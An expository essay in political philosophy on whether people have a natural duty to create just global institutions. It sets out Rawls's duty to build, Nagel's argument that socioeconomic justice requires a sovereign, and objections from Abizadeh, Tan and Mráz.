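# Whether There Is a Natural Duty to Create Global Institutions Where None Exist

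## What a natural duty to create institutions means

Political philosophers disagree about whether it is wrong to fail to help build a just institution that people need and that does not exist. The question seldom arises in a pure form within a country, because most people already live under courts, taxes and a legislature, and they argue about how well these work. It arises constantly between countries, where, for instance, no existing body can secure a decent minimum for everyone on earth. Those who think there should be such a body have to say who is at fault for its absence. The best-known argument that failing to help is wrong appeals to a *natural duty*, a moral duty that binds people regardless of any promise, consent or membership.

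### Rawls's statement of the duty

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) lists several natural duties, including the duties to help a person in need or danger and not to injure others. He treats the *natural duty of justice* as the fundamental one from the standpoint of justice. It requires people to support just institutions that already "exist and apply to us", and to follow their rules. People must also further just arrangements "not yet established", at least when they can do so "without too much cost to ourselves". This second requirement is the *duty to build*, and the dispute over global institutions is mostly about it.

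Rawls applies the limit on cost only to the duty to create institutions. Someone who lives under a just tax law must pay the tax even if they find it expensive, although Rawls allows that other moral reasons can sometimes outweigh the duty to comply. It is hard to say how high the limit is, because he first says that the help must not cost "too much" and later in the book that it must come at "little cost". If a rich country could set up a badly needed global fund by giving one per cent of its national income, many people would deny that this is too much, but fewer would call it little.

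The phrase "at least when" also creates uncertainty because, read strictly, it establishes the duty when the burden is small but leaves open whether the duty holds when the burden is large. Rawls fills this gap with a general remark about natural duties. He says that people must bring about a great good if they can do so fairly easily, but that a considerable burden releases them. Acting despite such a burden is supererogatory, meaning good but beyond duty. The duty to create institutions is therefore a requirement only up to a certain level of burden, and Rawls gives no method for determining that level.

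He argues for the duty from the *original position*, an imagined situation in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. He gives two main reasons why they would choose a natural duty of justice. The first is coherence, since they have already chosen principles for judging institutions, and a principle for individuals should be consistent with those. A legislator who had to assess a law by its justice and her own vote by its effect on total satisfaction would face conflicting requirements. The second is stability. If a constitution bound only those who had voluntarily accepted its benefits, citizens would wonder which of their neighbours it bound and would trust one another less, and the state might have to rely more on force.

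Stability is a good reason for a duty to comply with institutions but a much weaker reason for a duty to build them, because an institution that does not exist has no stability to protect. Rawls's case for the duty to build therefore depends largely on coherence, the idea that anyone who accepts certain principles for institutions has reason to want institutions that satisfy them. This is plausible, but it is rather weak support for a duty that could turn out to be demanding.

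### Natural duties and acquired obligations

Rawls uses "obligation" only for moral requirements that people take on through voluntary acts, such as promising, marrying, standing for office or joining a game. The rules of some practice fix what an obligation requires, and people normally owe it to particular others who are cooperating in the same scheme. A natural duty depends on none of these conditions. People cannot excuse cruelty by saying they never promised to be kind, and a promise not to kill would normally be absurd, because the duty already exists. Natural duties also hold between people regardless of which institutions they share.

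The contrast comes from an old debate about why anyone should obey the law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* sorts the answers into transactional accounts (based on consent, fairness or gratitude), associative accounts and natural duty accounts. Associative accounts base the duty on membership of a political community. Transactional accounts go back at least to Socrates, who took his long residence in Athens as an agreement to obey its laws, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*. Rawls once held a transactional view too. According to *Natural duty of justice* (Mandle and Reidy 2014), he thought that merely receiving benefits from a just scheme was enough to create an obligation to obey.

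Most of these accounts do not apply to institutions that do not yet exist, because nobody has benefited from them or is a member of them. Governments can promise by treaty to create an institution, and a country might owe its help as compensation for a past wrong. But if there is a general duty to create institutions, beyond these special cases, it must be a natural duty.

Ordinary moral judgement provides some evidence that people have natural duties towards institutions, and that these duties cross borders. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (1993), in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, discusses the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship that French agents blew up in Auckland harbour in 1985, killing one activist. Afterwards, French officials were unhelpful to the New Zealand police and, as many believe, urged their agents to lie in court. This seems wrong in addition to the bombing itself,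 even though the officials in Paris had never promised to respect New Zealand's courts and had probably not benefited from them. Waldron concludes that everyone everywhere has a duty not to undermine just institutions. His example shows that such duties need not stop at national borders, but it supports only a duty to leave a working institution alone, which is much less than a duty to create a missing one.

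On Waldron's account, an institution "applies to" a person, in Rawls's phrase, when part of its purpose is to do justice to that person's claims. New Zealand's welfare system exists to deal fairly with the claims of New Zealand residents, so they are insiders and must accept its decisions. A resident of France is normally an outsider and need only refrain from sabotaging it. Rawls uses the phrase only in the half of the duty that concerns complying with institutions. It would make little sense in the half that concerns creating them, because an institution has no insiders until somebody has decided whose claims it is to serve.

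### Institutions, sovereigns and legitimacy

Rawls defines an *institution* as a public system of rules that sets up offices and positions, with their rights, duties and powers, and provides penalties for breaking the rules. Parliaments, markets and systems of property are examples. He says an institution can be thought of either as rules on paper or as the conduct of people who follow them. It exists when people regularly act as the rules specify and share an understanding that the rules are to be followed. A signed charter that everyone ignores is therefore not yet an institution in the second sense. Building one requires changing what many people do and expect of each other, which no one can do alone.

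A *sovereign* is a body with supreme power to make and enforce law. Each state has one, but there is none above states, and a world state is at best a distant possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) notes the lack of a global sovereign when it sets out the view that justice differs at home and abroad.

A global institution can have much less power than a world state. The World Trade Organization has rules, offices and penalties, but no army, no general power to tax and no authority over most of what governments do. Critics of the view that coercion exists only inside states cite it because a country that refuses its terms risks losing access to world markets, which gives the organisation power over its members even though it is not sovereign. A duty to create global institutions could be a duty to create limited bodies like this,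 each for one task. Whether demands of justice can arise without a sovereign is a separate question.

*Legitimacy* is an institution's moral standing to make rules for those it governs. An institution may have it without being fully just; most people think that a decent democracy may collect taxes even if its tax code is somewhat unfair. Waldron uses the word more narrowly. He argues that people have a natural duty to obey an organisation only if it is just, it can do what it sets out to do, and there is a good reason to recognise it over any rival. He calls this last condition legitimacy. Two equally just schemes can be useless if both operate at once, as when one rule requires driving on the left and another requires driving on the right. An organisation that does not exist yet cannot do what it sets out to do, so Waldron's conditions cover when people must obey an institution but leave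 open when they must create one. Rival schemes are still a problem for founders, who may end up with no institution if each supports a different just design.

### Justice and beneficence

A person can have a duty to help someone who has no right to that help. Laura Valentini's *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances* illustrates this with two versions of a story. In the first, Jenny runs a company that delivers food to disabled people, and Carl has paid for the service and depends on it entirely. Jenny owes Carl the food. He may demand it, the state may force her to deliver it, and the resources she uses are, morally speaking, already his. In the second, Jenny is visiting a foreign country and meets Carl, who is poor and malnourished. She would act wrongly if she walked past him, but the resources are hers. Carl can at most ask for them, and he should be grateful if she helps.

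The first Jenny has a duty of *justice* and the second a duty of *beneficence*, the duty to help others from one's own resources. Only in the first case does the recipient have a claim right, which puts someone else under a duty and gives the holder the standing to demand that the duty be performed. Valentini infers that others may rightfully enforce duties of justice. She thinks that forcing someone to be beneficent always wrongs that person to some degree, even when the stakes are high enough to justify it overall. She also holds that duties of justice are more stringent than duties of beneficence when the stakes are equal.

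Valentini does not think that justice always needs a transaction, though the first version of the story might suggest it, because Carl's right there comes from a purchase. She holds that citizens have claims of justice against a capable state that they never chose to join. In the second version, she openly assumes that Jenny is entitled to what she has. She grants that some philosophers would dispute this, because they think the present distribution of wealth between countries is unjust. If they are right, Carl may already be entitled to what he asks for in the second version.

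The word "natural" also doesn't settle whether a duty to help create a global institution is a duty of justice or a duty of mutual aid. Rawls counts both as natural duties and limits both. The duty of mutual aid applies only when the helper runs no excessive risk or loss.

### Complying, reforming and building

Valentini uses three cases to distinguish the things the natural duty of justice may require. She is concerned with *socioeconomic justice*, which covers people's rights to resources and opportunities across a whole society.

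*Sweden Plus* is an imaginary state that secures all of its citizens' socioeconomic rights. In such a state, the duty is only to comply, which in practice means obeying the law.

*United Kingdom* is a legitimate state that does less for its citizens' rights than it could. Valentini cites official figures from 2017 showing about 4.6 million people in persistent poverty. The duty here is to reform the state. If taxes on the well-off are too low, justice requires a rich citizen to campaign for better taxes, not to start sending money to poorer citizens. Valentini argues that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and no individual can secure everybody's rights because that depends on directing what millions of other people do. Some philosophers, including G. A. Cohen, have challenged the view that principles of distributive justice bind institutions first and individuals only through them.

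*Global Arena* is the world as a whole, where no institution is capable of securing everyone's socioeconomic rights. Any duty here would be a duty to build one. Valentini calls an institution "capable" when it would have a high enough chance of success if it tried, though she sets no exact threshold. The United Kingdom passes this test, but Valentini argues that the United Nations is too loosely organised to pass and looks more like a failed state than a working one. She therefore counts replacing very weak institutions as building. The line between building and reform is not sharp, and a proposal to give an existing international agency real powers could reasonably count as either.

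The cases also differ in whom one can hold responsible. When British citizens go without what justice requires, there is a state that could have acted and did not. In Global Arena there is no such agent, so one can hold responsible only the many governments and individuals who might have created one.

### Whether there is an injustice, a duty, and a duty of justice

Whether the world is unjust, whether anyone has a duty to change it, and whether that duty is one of justice are separate questions, though arguments about global institutions often run them together. Valentini points out that a principle might entitle us to call the global order unjust without identifying anyone who must put it right, if no agent is able to act on it. She calls this a "normative gap". Conversely, neighbouring countries may have a clear duty to send help after an earthquake even though nobody has committed an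 injustice. People may also have a duty to build an institution that would end an injustice without owing that work to the victims. Valentini reaches this conclusion about much of what remains to be done when others refuse to do their share.

The last of the three questions matters in practice. If governments owe it to the world's poor to build an institution, the poor may demand it, and others may have grounds to pressure governments that fail to act. If the duty is one of beneficence, the poor can only request it, and pressure is harder to defend.

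Rawls's statement of the duty leaves unclear whether it extends across borders. He says that natural duties hold between all persons, which suggests that the duty to build institutions does too. But the arrangements people must further are those that satisfy his principles of justice, which he meant for the institutions of a single society. Some philosophers hold the *cosmopolitan conception*, on which people owe justice to all human beings as such, and institutions are the means of securing it. Others hold the *political conception*, a term from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, on which people owe one another socioeconomic justice only if they share certain political institutions, above all a sovereign state. On this second view, there would seem to be no socioeconomic injustice at the global level for the duty to remedy.

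## Nagel's argument that justice needs a sovereign

The best-known defence of the political conception is Nagel's 2005 article *The Problem of Global Justice*. Nagel's thesis concerns only socioeconomic justice. He accepts that there are international standards for fighting wars and respecting basic human rights, and he is willing to call these standards of justice in a broad sense. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel, in *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?*, sum up his thesis as the claim that there is no justice outside the state, but this is accurate only for socioeconomic justice.

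His question is also narrower than the question of what to do about global poverty. According to figures Nagel cites, which were a few years old when he wrote, about 20 per cent of the world's people lived on less than a dollar a day, while the 15 per cent in high-income economies had an average of seventy-five dollars a day. He calls this a disaster on humanitarian grounds, whatever one thinks about justice. Humanitarian duties depend on how badly off people are in absolute terms, while justice also concerns how people's positions compare and what causes the gap between them. If every country reached a decent minimum but some were still ten times richer than others, humanitarian duties would require little more. Nagel wants to know whether justice would still require anything.

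Nagel finds the choice between the two conceptions difficult. He grants that the cosmopolitan conception has considerable moral appeal and does not try to refute it, saying only that the political conception is probably correct. He also thinks most people in rich countries already accept the political conception, so it will affect what happens whether or not it is true.

### The argument step by step

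The article contains two arguments that connect justice with sovereignty. The first comes from the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes:

1. A just social order depends on very many people acting in coordinated ways, and on lasting institutions that shape their lives.
2. People cannot sustain this conduct, and often have no good reason to begin it, without assurance that enough others will do the same.
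3. In a large population, only a central authority that makes the rules and has a monopoly on enforcing them can give this assurance.
4. So a large population can have a just social order only under a sovereign.
5. The world has no sovereign, so it has no just global order.

The second argument is Nagel's own, although he develops it from ideas in Rawls:

6. Arbitrary inequalities, such as those that come from having poor parents, need a special justification only among people who stand in a certain relation to one another.
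7. People stand in that relation when an institution imposes rules on them by force and does so in their name, which makes them both subjects and joint authors of the rules.
8. States put their citizens in this relation. Existing international bodies do not put the world's population in it.
9. So the standards of socioeconomic justice do not apply to the world as a whole.
10. Nobody has a duty to enter this relation with people who are outside it.
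11. So nobody owes it to people abroad, as a matter of socioeconomic justice, to create institutions that would put everyone in this relation.

*Coercion, Responsibility and the Scope of Justice* (Mráz 2010), a critical study of Nagel, uses two terms that help to separate the arguments. If an *instrumental condition* of justice is missing, demands of justice still arise but cannot be met, whereas without an *existence condition* they do not arise at all. Hobbes's argument, as a cosmopolitan would read it, makes a sovereign an instrumental condition. Nagel's second argument makes a sovereign an existence condition, which leads to the *sovereignty condition*, the claim that standards of socioeconomic justice apply only where there is a sovereign.

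### Why even people who want justice need assurance

Hobbes thought the rules of justice serve everyone's interest if everyone follows them. But a person who keeps contracts and lays down weapons while others do neither will lose out, so self-interested people will follow the rules only if they are assured that others will too. This is the *assurance problem*. A sovereign solves it by punishing those who break the rules, which aligns each person's interest with the common interest.

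Nagel adds that the problem does not depend on selfishness. Imagine that many people around the world sincerely want a fair global tax to pay for schools. If one of them decides to pay her share at once, she has no agreed scale for working out what it is, no collector to send it to, and no reason to think that her payment will be part of a working system. She can make a donation, which may be admirable but is not a just tax. Even if nearly everyone shared her ideal, they would still need someone to settle the terms, and a small number of defectors could bring the scheme down. Nagel concludes that people in this position have only an aspiration to justice. They can be willing to support just institutions if these become possible, and they may feel frustrated in the meantime.

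Hobbes did not worry about the lack of a sovereign above states. He described kings as facing each other like gladiators, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours, but he thought their subjects could still work and live in safety. If the point of justice is to secure each person's interests, a well-run state is enough. Nagel points out that this answer is less satisfying to anyone who thinks justice has other grounds, such as fairness between people whose starting points in life differ through no fault of their own.

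The first argument is therefore a problem for cosmopolitans as well. If only a sovereign can make a large-scale system of justice work, the institutions they need to secure justice worldwide do not exist. Nagel says that separate sovereign states are an "unfortunate obstacle" for the cosmopolitan. He adds that cosmopolitans might be unable, strictly speaking, to call the world order unjust, since on Hobbes's view only a functioning system under a sovereign can be just or unjust. But they would still regard the absence of justice as a defect, and to be consistent they would have to want common institutions that could remedy it. These would not have to abolish states, since Nagel allows that cosmopolitans could be satisfied with a federal system in which fellow citizens kept special responsibilities to one another, provided that its global part prevented these responsibilities from producing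 large-scale injustice.

Someone who accepts both Hobbes's argument and the cosmopolitan conception has a reason to build a global authority. Hobbes's argument identifies what is missing but does not settle who has a claim to it. People in a village without a well still need water, so they have a reason to dig one. Anyone who wants to deny such a duty must rely on the second argument.

### Subjects and joint authors

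Rawls objected to inequalities that come from features people cannot control, such as their race, sex, natural talents and parents' wealth. Many of his readers thought nationality belonged on the same list, since a child no more deserves to be born in a rich country than in a rich family. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Thomas Pogge, who called nationality "just one further deep contingency", alongside genetic endowment, race, gender and social class.

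Nagel agrees that nobody deserves their nationality, and he admits that it is somewhat surprising to let an arbitrary fact determine where the objection to arbitrariness applies. He replies that Rawls never relied on a universal principle against undeserved inequality. On his reading, Rawls objects to a society making people participate in a joint enterprise, backed by force, that produces such inequalities. Large effects on people's lives are necessary but not sufficient for this objection.

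Nagel calls the missing element an engagement of the will. A citizen whose state provides much better schools for children in wealthy districts, for example, must pay the taxes that support the system and obey the laws that maintain it, even if she voted against them. The state also acts in her name, so she shares responsibility for what it does. She did not choose to be subject to the system or responsible for it. Because the state demands her active cooperation, it owes her and the children in poorer districts a reason to accept the system, and without one its demands would be pure coercion. The reason has to cover the system as a whole, but private citizens may still favour their own families and compete in business.

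Nagel thinks a country has no duty to give foreigners' interests the same weight as its citizens' when it controls immigration, even though turning a person away at the border may change that person's life more than any tax law changes a citizen's. His reason is that the country enforces its immigration rules against foreigners without claiming to make the rules in their name or asking them to accept or uphold them. It must still respect their human rights, and Nagel says that in extreme circumstances, such as those that asylum law is meant to cover, refusing entry can violate these rights or the duty to rescue people in need.

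On Nagel's account, a state does not have to be a democracy for its people to have claims of justice. In a footnote, he takes up a question from the legal scholar Robert Post about colonial rule and military occupation, such as the occupations of Germany and Japan after the Second World War. Nagel thinks people under these regimes are owed justice even though they did not write the laws. His reason is that a regime that claims authority governs in their name, in the broad sense that it expects them to uphold a legal system that it says serves their interests.

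Four years earlier, the philosopher Michael Blake had also concluded that distributive justice is limited to the state, by asking how a state can justify coercing people who have a right to autonomy. Nagel's argument differs because he thinks a duty of equal treatment requires both coercion and joint authorship, so neither force nor cooperation alone would be enough to create one.

### Why fellow citizens might have special claims

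Many parts of Nagel's conclusion are ordinary. People already accept that different principles apply to different relationships. A voter may think that the tax system should favour the worst-off without thinking that she must choose her friends or divide her will by the same rule. Rawls did not apply his principles of justice to churches or universities, and he held that the right principle for a thing depends on its nature. Nagel contrasts this with what the philosopher Liam Murphy calls *monism*, the view that the same basic principles must apply to institutions and to personal choices. If monism is false inside a country, there is no general reason to expect the same principles to apply to a country and to the world. Those who think the principles differ must still explain why, and joint responsibility for coercive law is a serious explanation.

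Nagel's argument fits common judgements about responsibility. A French citizen might think that a law segregating schools would be equally wrong in France and in a distant country. But only in France would officials enforce it in her name, with her money and with her obedience. She would have to answer for the French law in a way she would not for the foreign one, even if both caused the same harm. This is a difference in kind, because co-authoring a policy is different from caring a little more about the people it affects.

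Inequality between people who share no institutions also seems different from inequality within a state. Imagine two islands whose inhabitants have never heard of one another. People on both islands have enough to live on, but one island has better soil and its people are twice as rich. It is hard to see what injustice the richer islanders have committed. Suppose instead that a single government rules both islands and spends most of its revenue on the richer one. The poorer islanders clearly have a complaint about how their government treats them, even if the income gap has not changed.

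Trade alone may not create the same complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the political philosopher Brian Barry on the prehistoric trade in pottery and weapons. He wrote that we would hardly think of the Beaker Folk, a prehistoric European people, as "forming a single cooperative enterprise with their trading partners". People can benefit from trade for centuries without becoming jointly responsible for how wealth is distributed in each other's societies.

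Nagel's version of the view does not depend on a common language, ancestry or culture. Anyone who becomes a member of a political community gains the same claims as the other members, so the principle is universal but conditional on membership. It also does not treat nations as more important than individuals. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls made "peoples" the units of international morality and argued that liberal states should tolerate some non-liberal ones. Nagel thinks this is a mistake and holds that respect for other societies comes from respect for the human rights of the people in them. He concedes that the political conception is very convenient for the citizens of rich countries, but says this does not make it false.

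Nagel's argument better explains why citizenship gives people additional claims against each other than why people without a common state have no claims at all against large inequalities. The island example shows only that such claims need some relation between people, and it leaves open whether a weaker relation than joint membership of a state could be enough.

### What people owe each other without a sovereign

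Nagel thinks that some moral requirements hold between all human beings. Everyone has rights that limit what others may do to them, including rights against violence, slavery and coercion. Freedom of speech and religion also limit how political power may be used. People have these rights before any state exists, and no government may ignore them just because the victims are foreigners. Nagel thinks people also have a duty to relieve others of extreme threats, such as starvation or early death from preventable disease, when they can do so without seriously sacrificing their own ends.

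These requirements form what can be called a humanitarian minimum. Nagel bases it on the Kantian test that a principle must be one everyone could accept as binding on everyone. The interests these rules protect are fundamental, and the burdens they impose are statistically much lighter, though a burden can be heavy in a particular case, since a person may not kill an innocent bystander even to save their own life. Everyone still has reason to want the protection, despite the small risk of having to bear such a burden. He thinks the demands on rich countries would not be terribly heavy if all of those countries did their part.

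Nagel's humanitarian minimum already gives some support to building global institutions. A person can refrain from torturing others without any institution, but rescuing people in desperate situations worldwide takes organisation. Nagel adds that human rights create a secondary duty to do something, if we can, to protect people in other societies from the worst violations. On a world scale, this is practically impossible without agreed ways of verifying abuses and enforcing rules. Charities and groups such as Amnesty International can do part of the work, but larger efforts need international bodies that states fund and whose decisions they enforce. He gives the World Bank and the International Criminal Court as partial or hoped-for examples. He also suggests that a system of assessments or taxes could raise money for development and emergencies more effectively than voluntary contributions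 do.

Someone can therefore accept all of Nagel's second argument and still believe in a duty to create a global famine fund with power to tax governments. The duty would rest on the urgency of hunger, and it would end when everyone had reached the minimum. A fund that went on to reduce the gap between comfortable and rich countries would need a different justification, and on the political conception there is none. This limit is substantial, but it would matter most in a world much less poor than the one Nagel describes.

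### Why he thinks trade bodies do not trigger more

States have already created many international bodies, so the claim that the world lacks the right kind of institution needs a defence. Nagel distinguishes bodies to which states have delegated authority by treaty, such as the European Court of Justice, whose rulings national courts carry out, from bodies that member states fund and control, such as the World Health Organization and the International Monetary Fund. There are also informal networks of officials, such as the Basel Committee, in which representatives of thirteen central banks were setting common standards for bank supervision when Nagel wrote. He accepts that governments increasingly work through such networks. In his view, all of these arrangements connect states or parts of states, and are responsible to individuals through governments.

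The World Trade Organization affects people deeply, since its rules can determine whether a farmer is able to sell abroad. But Nagel sees it as the result of bargaining between states pursuing their own interests, and he does not think it acts in the farmer's name or asks the farmer to authorise its decisions. A government may have strong incentives to join and may lose a lot by leaving, but Nagel still counts membership as voluntary. He thinks a voluntary association is morally different from an authority that people cannot refuse.

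Nagel compares trade agreements with private contracts. Two companies in one country make their contract against a background of taxes and property laws, and citizens can demand that this background be just. Contracts between states have no such background, so he calls them "pure". They resemble the contracts that libertarians favour, in which the parties keep what they bargained for and nobody corrects the overall distribution.

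An obvious objection is that relations between people come in degrees. Nagel says he is less closely connected to a coffee grower in Brazil or a worker in the Philippines who assembles his computer than to the Californian who picks his lettuce or the New Yorker who irons his shirt, but property laws, currency markets and trade rules connect him to all four. This suggests that people owe more justice to those with whom they share more institutions. Nagel calls this a natural proposal and says that the right answer is not at all clear, but he finds it less plausible than either one standard for everyone or a high standard inside the state and a low one outside. He cannot see why trade bodies would create even a weak presumption of equal treatment if they do not act in the name of individuals.

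Nagel concedes that a state is complicit in the injustice of a grossly unjust regime if it actively supports that regime, for instance through its economic dealings. He also concedes that bargaining between states should show some humanity, which he thinks mostly means letting poor countries use their lower labour costs to compete in world markets. He considers it indecent for rich countries to subsidise their own farmers when this shuts out products from developing countries. He treats these concessions as limits on how states may bargain, and they do not turn the bargain into a system of social justice.

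Nagel's answer about military occupation makes his position on trade harder to defend. If an occupying army can govern people in their name without consulting them, acting in someone's name cannot require much participation. This makes it less obvious that trade rules, which governments enforce on their populations and describe as beneficial to them, are not also imposed in those people's name. Mráz reports that Cohen and Sabel do not challenge much of the theory but doubt that the facts about global institutions support as narrow a limit as Nagel intended. A. J. Julius and Arash Abizadeh question the theory itself.

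### Whether anyone must join with outsiders

Even if people in different countries have no claims of justice against each other because they lack a common sovereign, they might still have a duty to create one. Similarly, a patient may have no claim to a particular doctor's care until the doctor accepts them, but that leaves open whether the doctor may refuse every patient. Nagel rules out a duty to create a common sovereign by further claiming that nobody has to enter into that relation with others.

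Nagel compares citizenship with family life. People who marry and have children acquire demanding responsibilities, but they had no duty to marry or have children, and they may arrange their lives to avoid doing either. On the political conception, he says, societies may likewise avoid political ties that would make them answerable for one another's inequalities. Everyone may have a right to live in a just society, but this is a right to have their own society governed justly. It does not follow that anyone has a duty to live in a just society with everyone else.

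The comparison with marriage clarifies the claim but gives it limited support. Few people think marriage should be a duty, largely because people need control over their intimate lives, and joining a global tax authority would not threaten that control. Nagel himself also stresses that people do not choose to be citizens. His more general denial that morality contains any universal pressure towards equality supports the claim better. If there is no such pressure, two unconnected societies are not missing anything that equality requires. Cosmopolitans will reject this denial, and Nagel says he is not trying to prove them wrong.

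Nagel does think that all human beings have a duty to create and support some state, to escape the lawless condition called the *state of nature*. The purpose of this duty is to secure peace and protect the most basic rights. People can fulfil it with whatever community is available, and they do not owe it to all of humanity. Once a state exists, its members acquire stronger duties of equality to one another. Nagel also says that someone who accepts the political conception might hold that there is a secondary duty to promote just institutions in societies that lack them.

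Mráz argues that these positions are inconsistent. He thinks that if insecure rights are a reason for individuals to leave the state of nature, similar reasons should apply to states that have no authority above them, so those states should form a global political community. Nagel could reply that states can protect basic rights fairly well without a world government, much as Hobbes said of kings and their subjects. That reply is weaker wherever states cannot give their citizens basic security on their own.

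### Unjust power before justice

In the last part of the article, Nagel considers how global institutions might come about and sees a dilemma for rich countries. They want more effective international institutions to manage trade, security and the environment. But a body strong enough to impose decisions will face demands that it be democratic and distribute benefits and burdens fairly, and rich countries do not want to owe foreigners what they owe their own citizens. He attributes the United States' refusal to accept the Kyoto Protocol on emissions or join the International Criminal Court to resistance to losing sovereignty. Similarly, he thinks European populations' unwillingness to accept the demands of justice that a federal democracy would face is a greater obstacle to creating one than the lack of a common public, which people often blame.

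Nagel claims that, historically, power has usually come before legitimacy. First a ruler or group concentrates power for its own purposes. The people under that power then demand, through reform or the threat of revolution, that it serve their interests and give them a say. They can do this because there is now a central power to make demands on. The thirteen former British colonies would not have agreed unanimously to form the United States without protection for slavery. Abraham Lincoln later fought to preserve the union, and in Nagel's account he knew that progress towards democracy and justice depended on keeping sovereign power over the whole territory. Later struggles for equality were possible because that central power survived.

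Nagel expects the same at the global level. He suggests that the most likely route to some kind of global justice is through global structures that are clearly unjust and illegitimate but that the most powerful states find tolerable. Their institutions would serve common interests and reflect unequal bargaining power, and people could later try to use them for fairer purposes. He concludes that the path from anarchy to justice must pass through injustice. He presents this as speculation and says it does not depend on whether the political or the cosmopolitan conception is right.

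Nagel's warning mainly concerns what people should insist on when they want to found a global institution justly from the start. Suppose they design a global health fund in which every country has a vote in proportion to its population. If the richest states will join only with a veto, the founders may have to choose between an unfair fund and none. On Nagel's view, the unfair fund could be worth having, provided that its members can contest the veto later. But he is predicting how institutions will come about, and his prediction does not excuse any particular injustice. It does not imply that the founders should seek unfairness, or that the countries without a veto have no complaint. If the powerful states would accept either of two designs, the founders have every reason to choose the fairer one.

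Rawls's duty to build is a duty to further *just* arrangements. Helping to set up an unjust body would therefore fulfil it only if the body were a real step towards a just one, and founders can seldom be confident of that. On the political conception, the lack of a global authority is not a socioeconomic injustice, so creating an unfair one would at first add to the injustice in the world. Nagel accepts this odd consequence. A cosmopolitan can describe the same event as an improvement on an already defective situation, and so has a clearer reason to take part.

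The historical evidence is also limited because it comes mostly from territorial states. Many of these grew by conquest, which Nagel says is no longer an option on a larger scale. He leaves open whether voluntary agreement can concentrate enough power instead. The American case suggests a reason for doubt, since the southern states tried to leave when they thought slavery was at risk, and it took a war to keep them in. A state can usually withdraw from an international body when others press it to accept fairer terms. Even when nobody leaves, founding terms can be hard to change. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have had their veto since 1945, and any amendment to the UN Charter needs their ratification.

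Governments can also foresee the process that Nagel describes. He himself says that rich countries already fear the demands that strong institutions would bring. If so, they have a reason to keep new institutions weak or to entrench their own advantages when founding them. People who accept an unjust institution in the hope of reforming it may then find that its founders designed it to prevent reform.

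## Objections to the sovereignty condition

Nagel's conclusion depends on the sense in which justice requires a sovereign. A fair trial, for example, requires an accusation, an impartial judge and, if the accused does not speak the court's language, an interpreter, but not all in the same way. Until there is an accusation, nobody has a claim to a trial, and nobody has to accuse people so that they can have one. Once accused, a person can demand a judge and an interpreter if the court has not provided them.

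In *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, the political theorist Arash Abizadeh (2007) distinguishes three ways in which justice may require institutions. An *existence condition* must be met before justice demands anything, as there must be an accusation before anyone is owed a fair trial. A *constitutive condition* is part of what justice consists in, as a judge is part of a fair trial. An *instrumental condition* helps bring justice about, as an interpreter helps make a trial fair. If a constitutive or instrumental condition is missing, justice demands that people supply it if they can. People may therefore have a duty to create a sovereign if it is only an instrument of justice, but if it is an existence condition, justice demands nothing until a sovereign exists.

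### Whether institutions are only a means

Abizadeh thinks many of Rawls's followers have confused these conditions. They argue that justice is not global because its primary subject is the *basic structure*, meaning a society's main political and economic institutions, and there is no global basic structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge reply that the institutions of world trade already form one. Abizadeh argues that even if there were no global basic structure, it would not follow that justice is not global. The claim that principles of justice apply to institutions is about the *site* of justice, the kind of thing the principles regulate, whereas the conclusion is about its *scope*, the range of people who have claims on one another. Similarly, even if a country should care for the sick mainly through hospitals, it does not follow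 that people in a district without a hospital have no claim to treatment.

Rawls's reason for focusing on institutions supports Abizadeh's reading. A long series of individually fair exchanges can concentrate wealth until later exchanges are no longer fair. Individuals usually cannot foresee this or prevent it by their own conduct, so institutions such as taxation have to keep the background conditions fair. On this account, institutions are a means of making people's dealings fair. Abizadeh infers that justice demands nothing of people who have no dealings with one another, but that people who already trade and work together without such institutions ought to create them if they can. If just global institutions turned out to be impossible, people would still have to use the second-best means available.

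Abizadeh's inference is a good objection to anyone who shares Rawls's reason for focusing on institutions, but Nagel focuses on them for a different reason. He thinks institutions that use force in people's name create the relation that makes inequality objectionable. Abizadeh accepts that the basic structure could be an existence condition under a theory of this kind, so he needs a separate objection to Nagel.

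Kok-Chor Tan (2006), in *The Boundary of Justice and the Justice of Boundaries*, distinguishes the claim that nobody can enforce distributive justice without a world state from the claim that distributive justice does not arise without one. This distinction weakens the argument that Nagel takes from Hobbes, because a requirement can make sense even if nobody enforces it. Tan's example is the United Nations target that developed countries give 0.7 per cent of their GDP in aid. One can regard this as a requirement of justice and think that the many countries that miss it have failed in their duty. Tan also doubts that enforcement needs a world state, since international courts and other bodies can lead governments to comply and to expect others to do the same.

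Nagel could reply that existing bodies succeed because they require relatively little of governments, and that a large redistributive tax would give governments much stronger reasons to defect. This may well be true, but it shows only that a sovereign is a necessary means to some kinds of justice. Tan thinks the stronger case against global equality is Nagel's second argument, that demands of equality do not arise outside a shared legal order.

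### How a duty of justice could come before institutions

If Nagel is right that socioeconomic justice arises only inside certain institutions, it is puzzling how creating them could be a duty of justice, because that duty would have to exist before the institutions that make such duties possible.

One answer is that people have a moral duty to create the institutions, but not a duty of justice. Similarly, when a child has lost both parents, nobody yet owes her what a guardian owes, but her community ought to appoint a guardian, and this duty is not itself one of a guardian's duties. A duty to create a relationship so that special duties will exist within it is not contradictory.

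This answer fits Nagel's views well, but it supports a duty to create an institution only where people already need one. The community must appoint a guardian because the child already needs one. People dying of preventable diseases also urgently need help, which could justify a duty to create a global health authority. It is less clear what prior need would justify an institution to reduce the gap between two comfortable countries. Nagel denies that people already have a claim to be more equal with foreigners, so saying that they do only asserts the point in dispute.

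Such a duty might still lead to equality indirectly. If Mráz is right that the reasons for leaving the state of nature also require a global authority, people have a duty to create an authority that would give rise to egalitarian demands. Suppose only a world government could prevent nuclear war. People would then have to create one for the sake of security, and would acquire claims to economic equality as a result. Nagel's best reply is that people should create the weakest body that can provide this security, such as an inspectorate with no power to tax. The duty would therefore lead to equality only if weaker bodies would fail.

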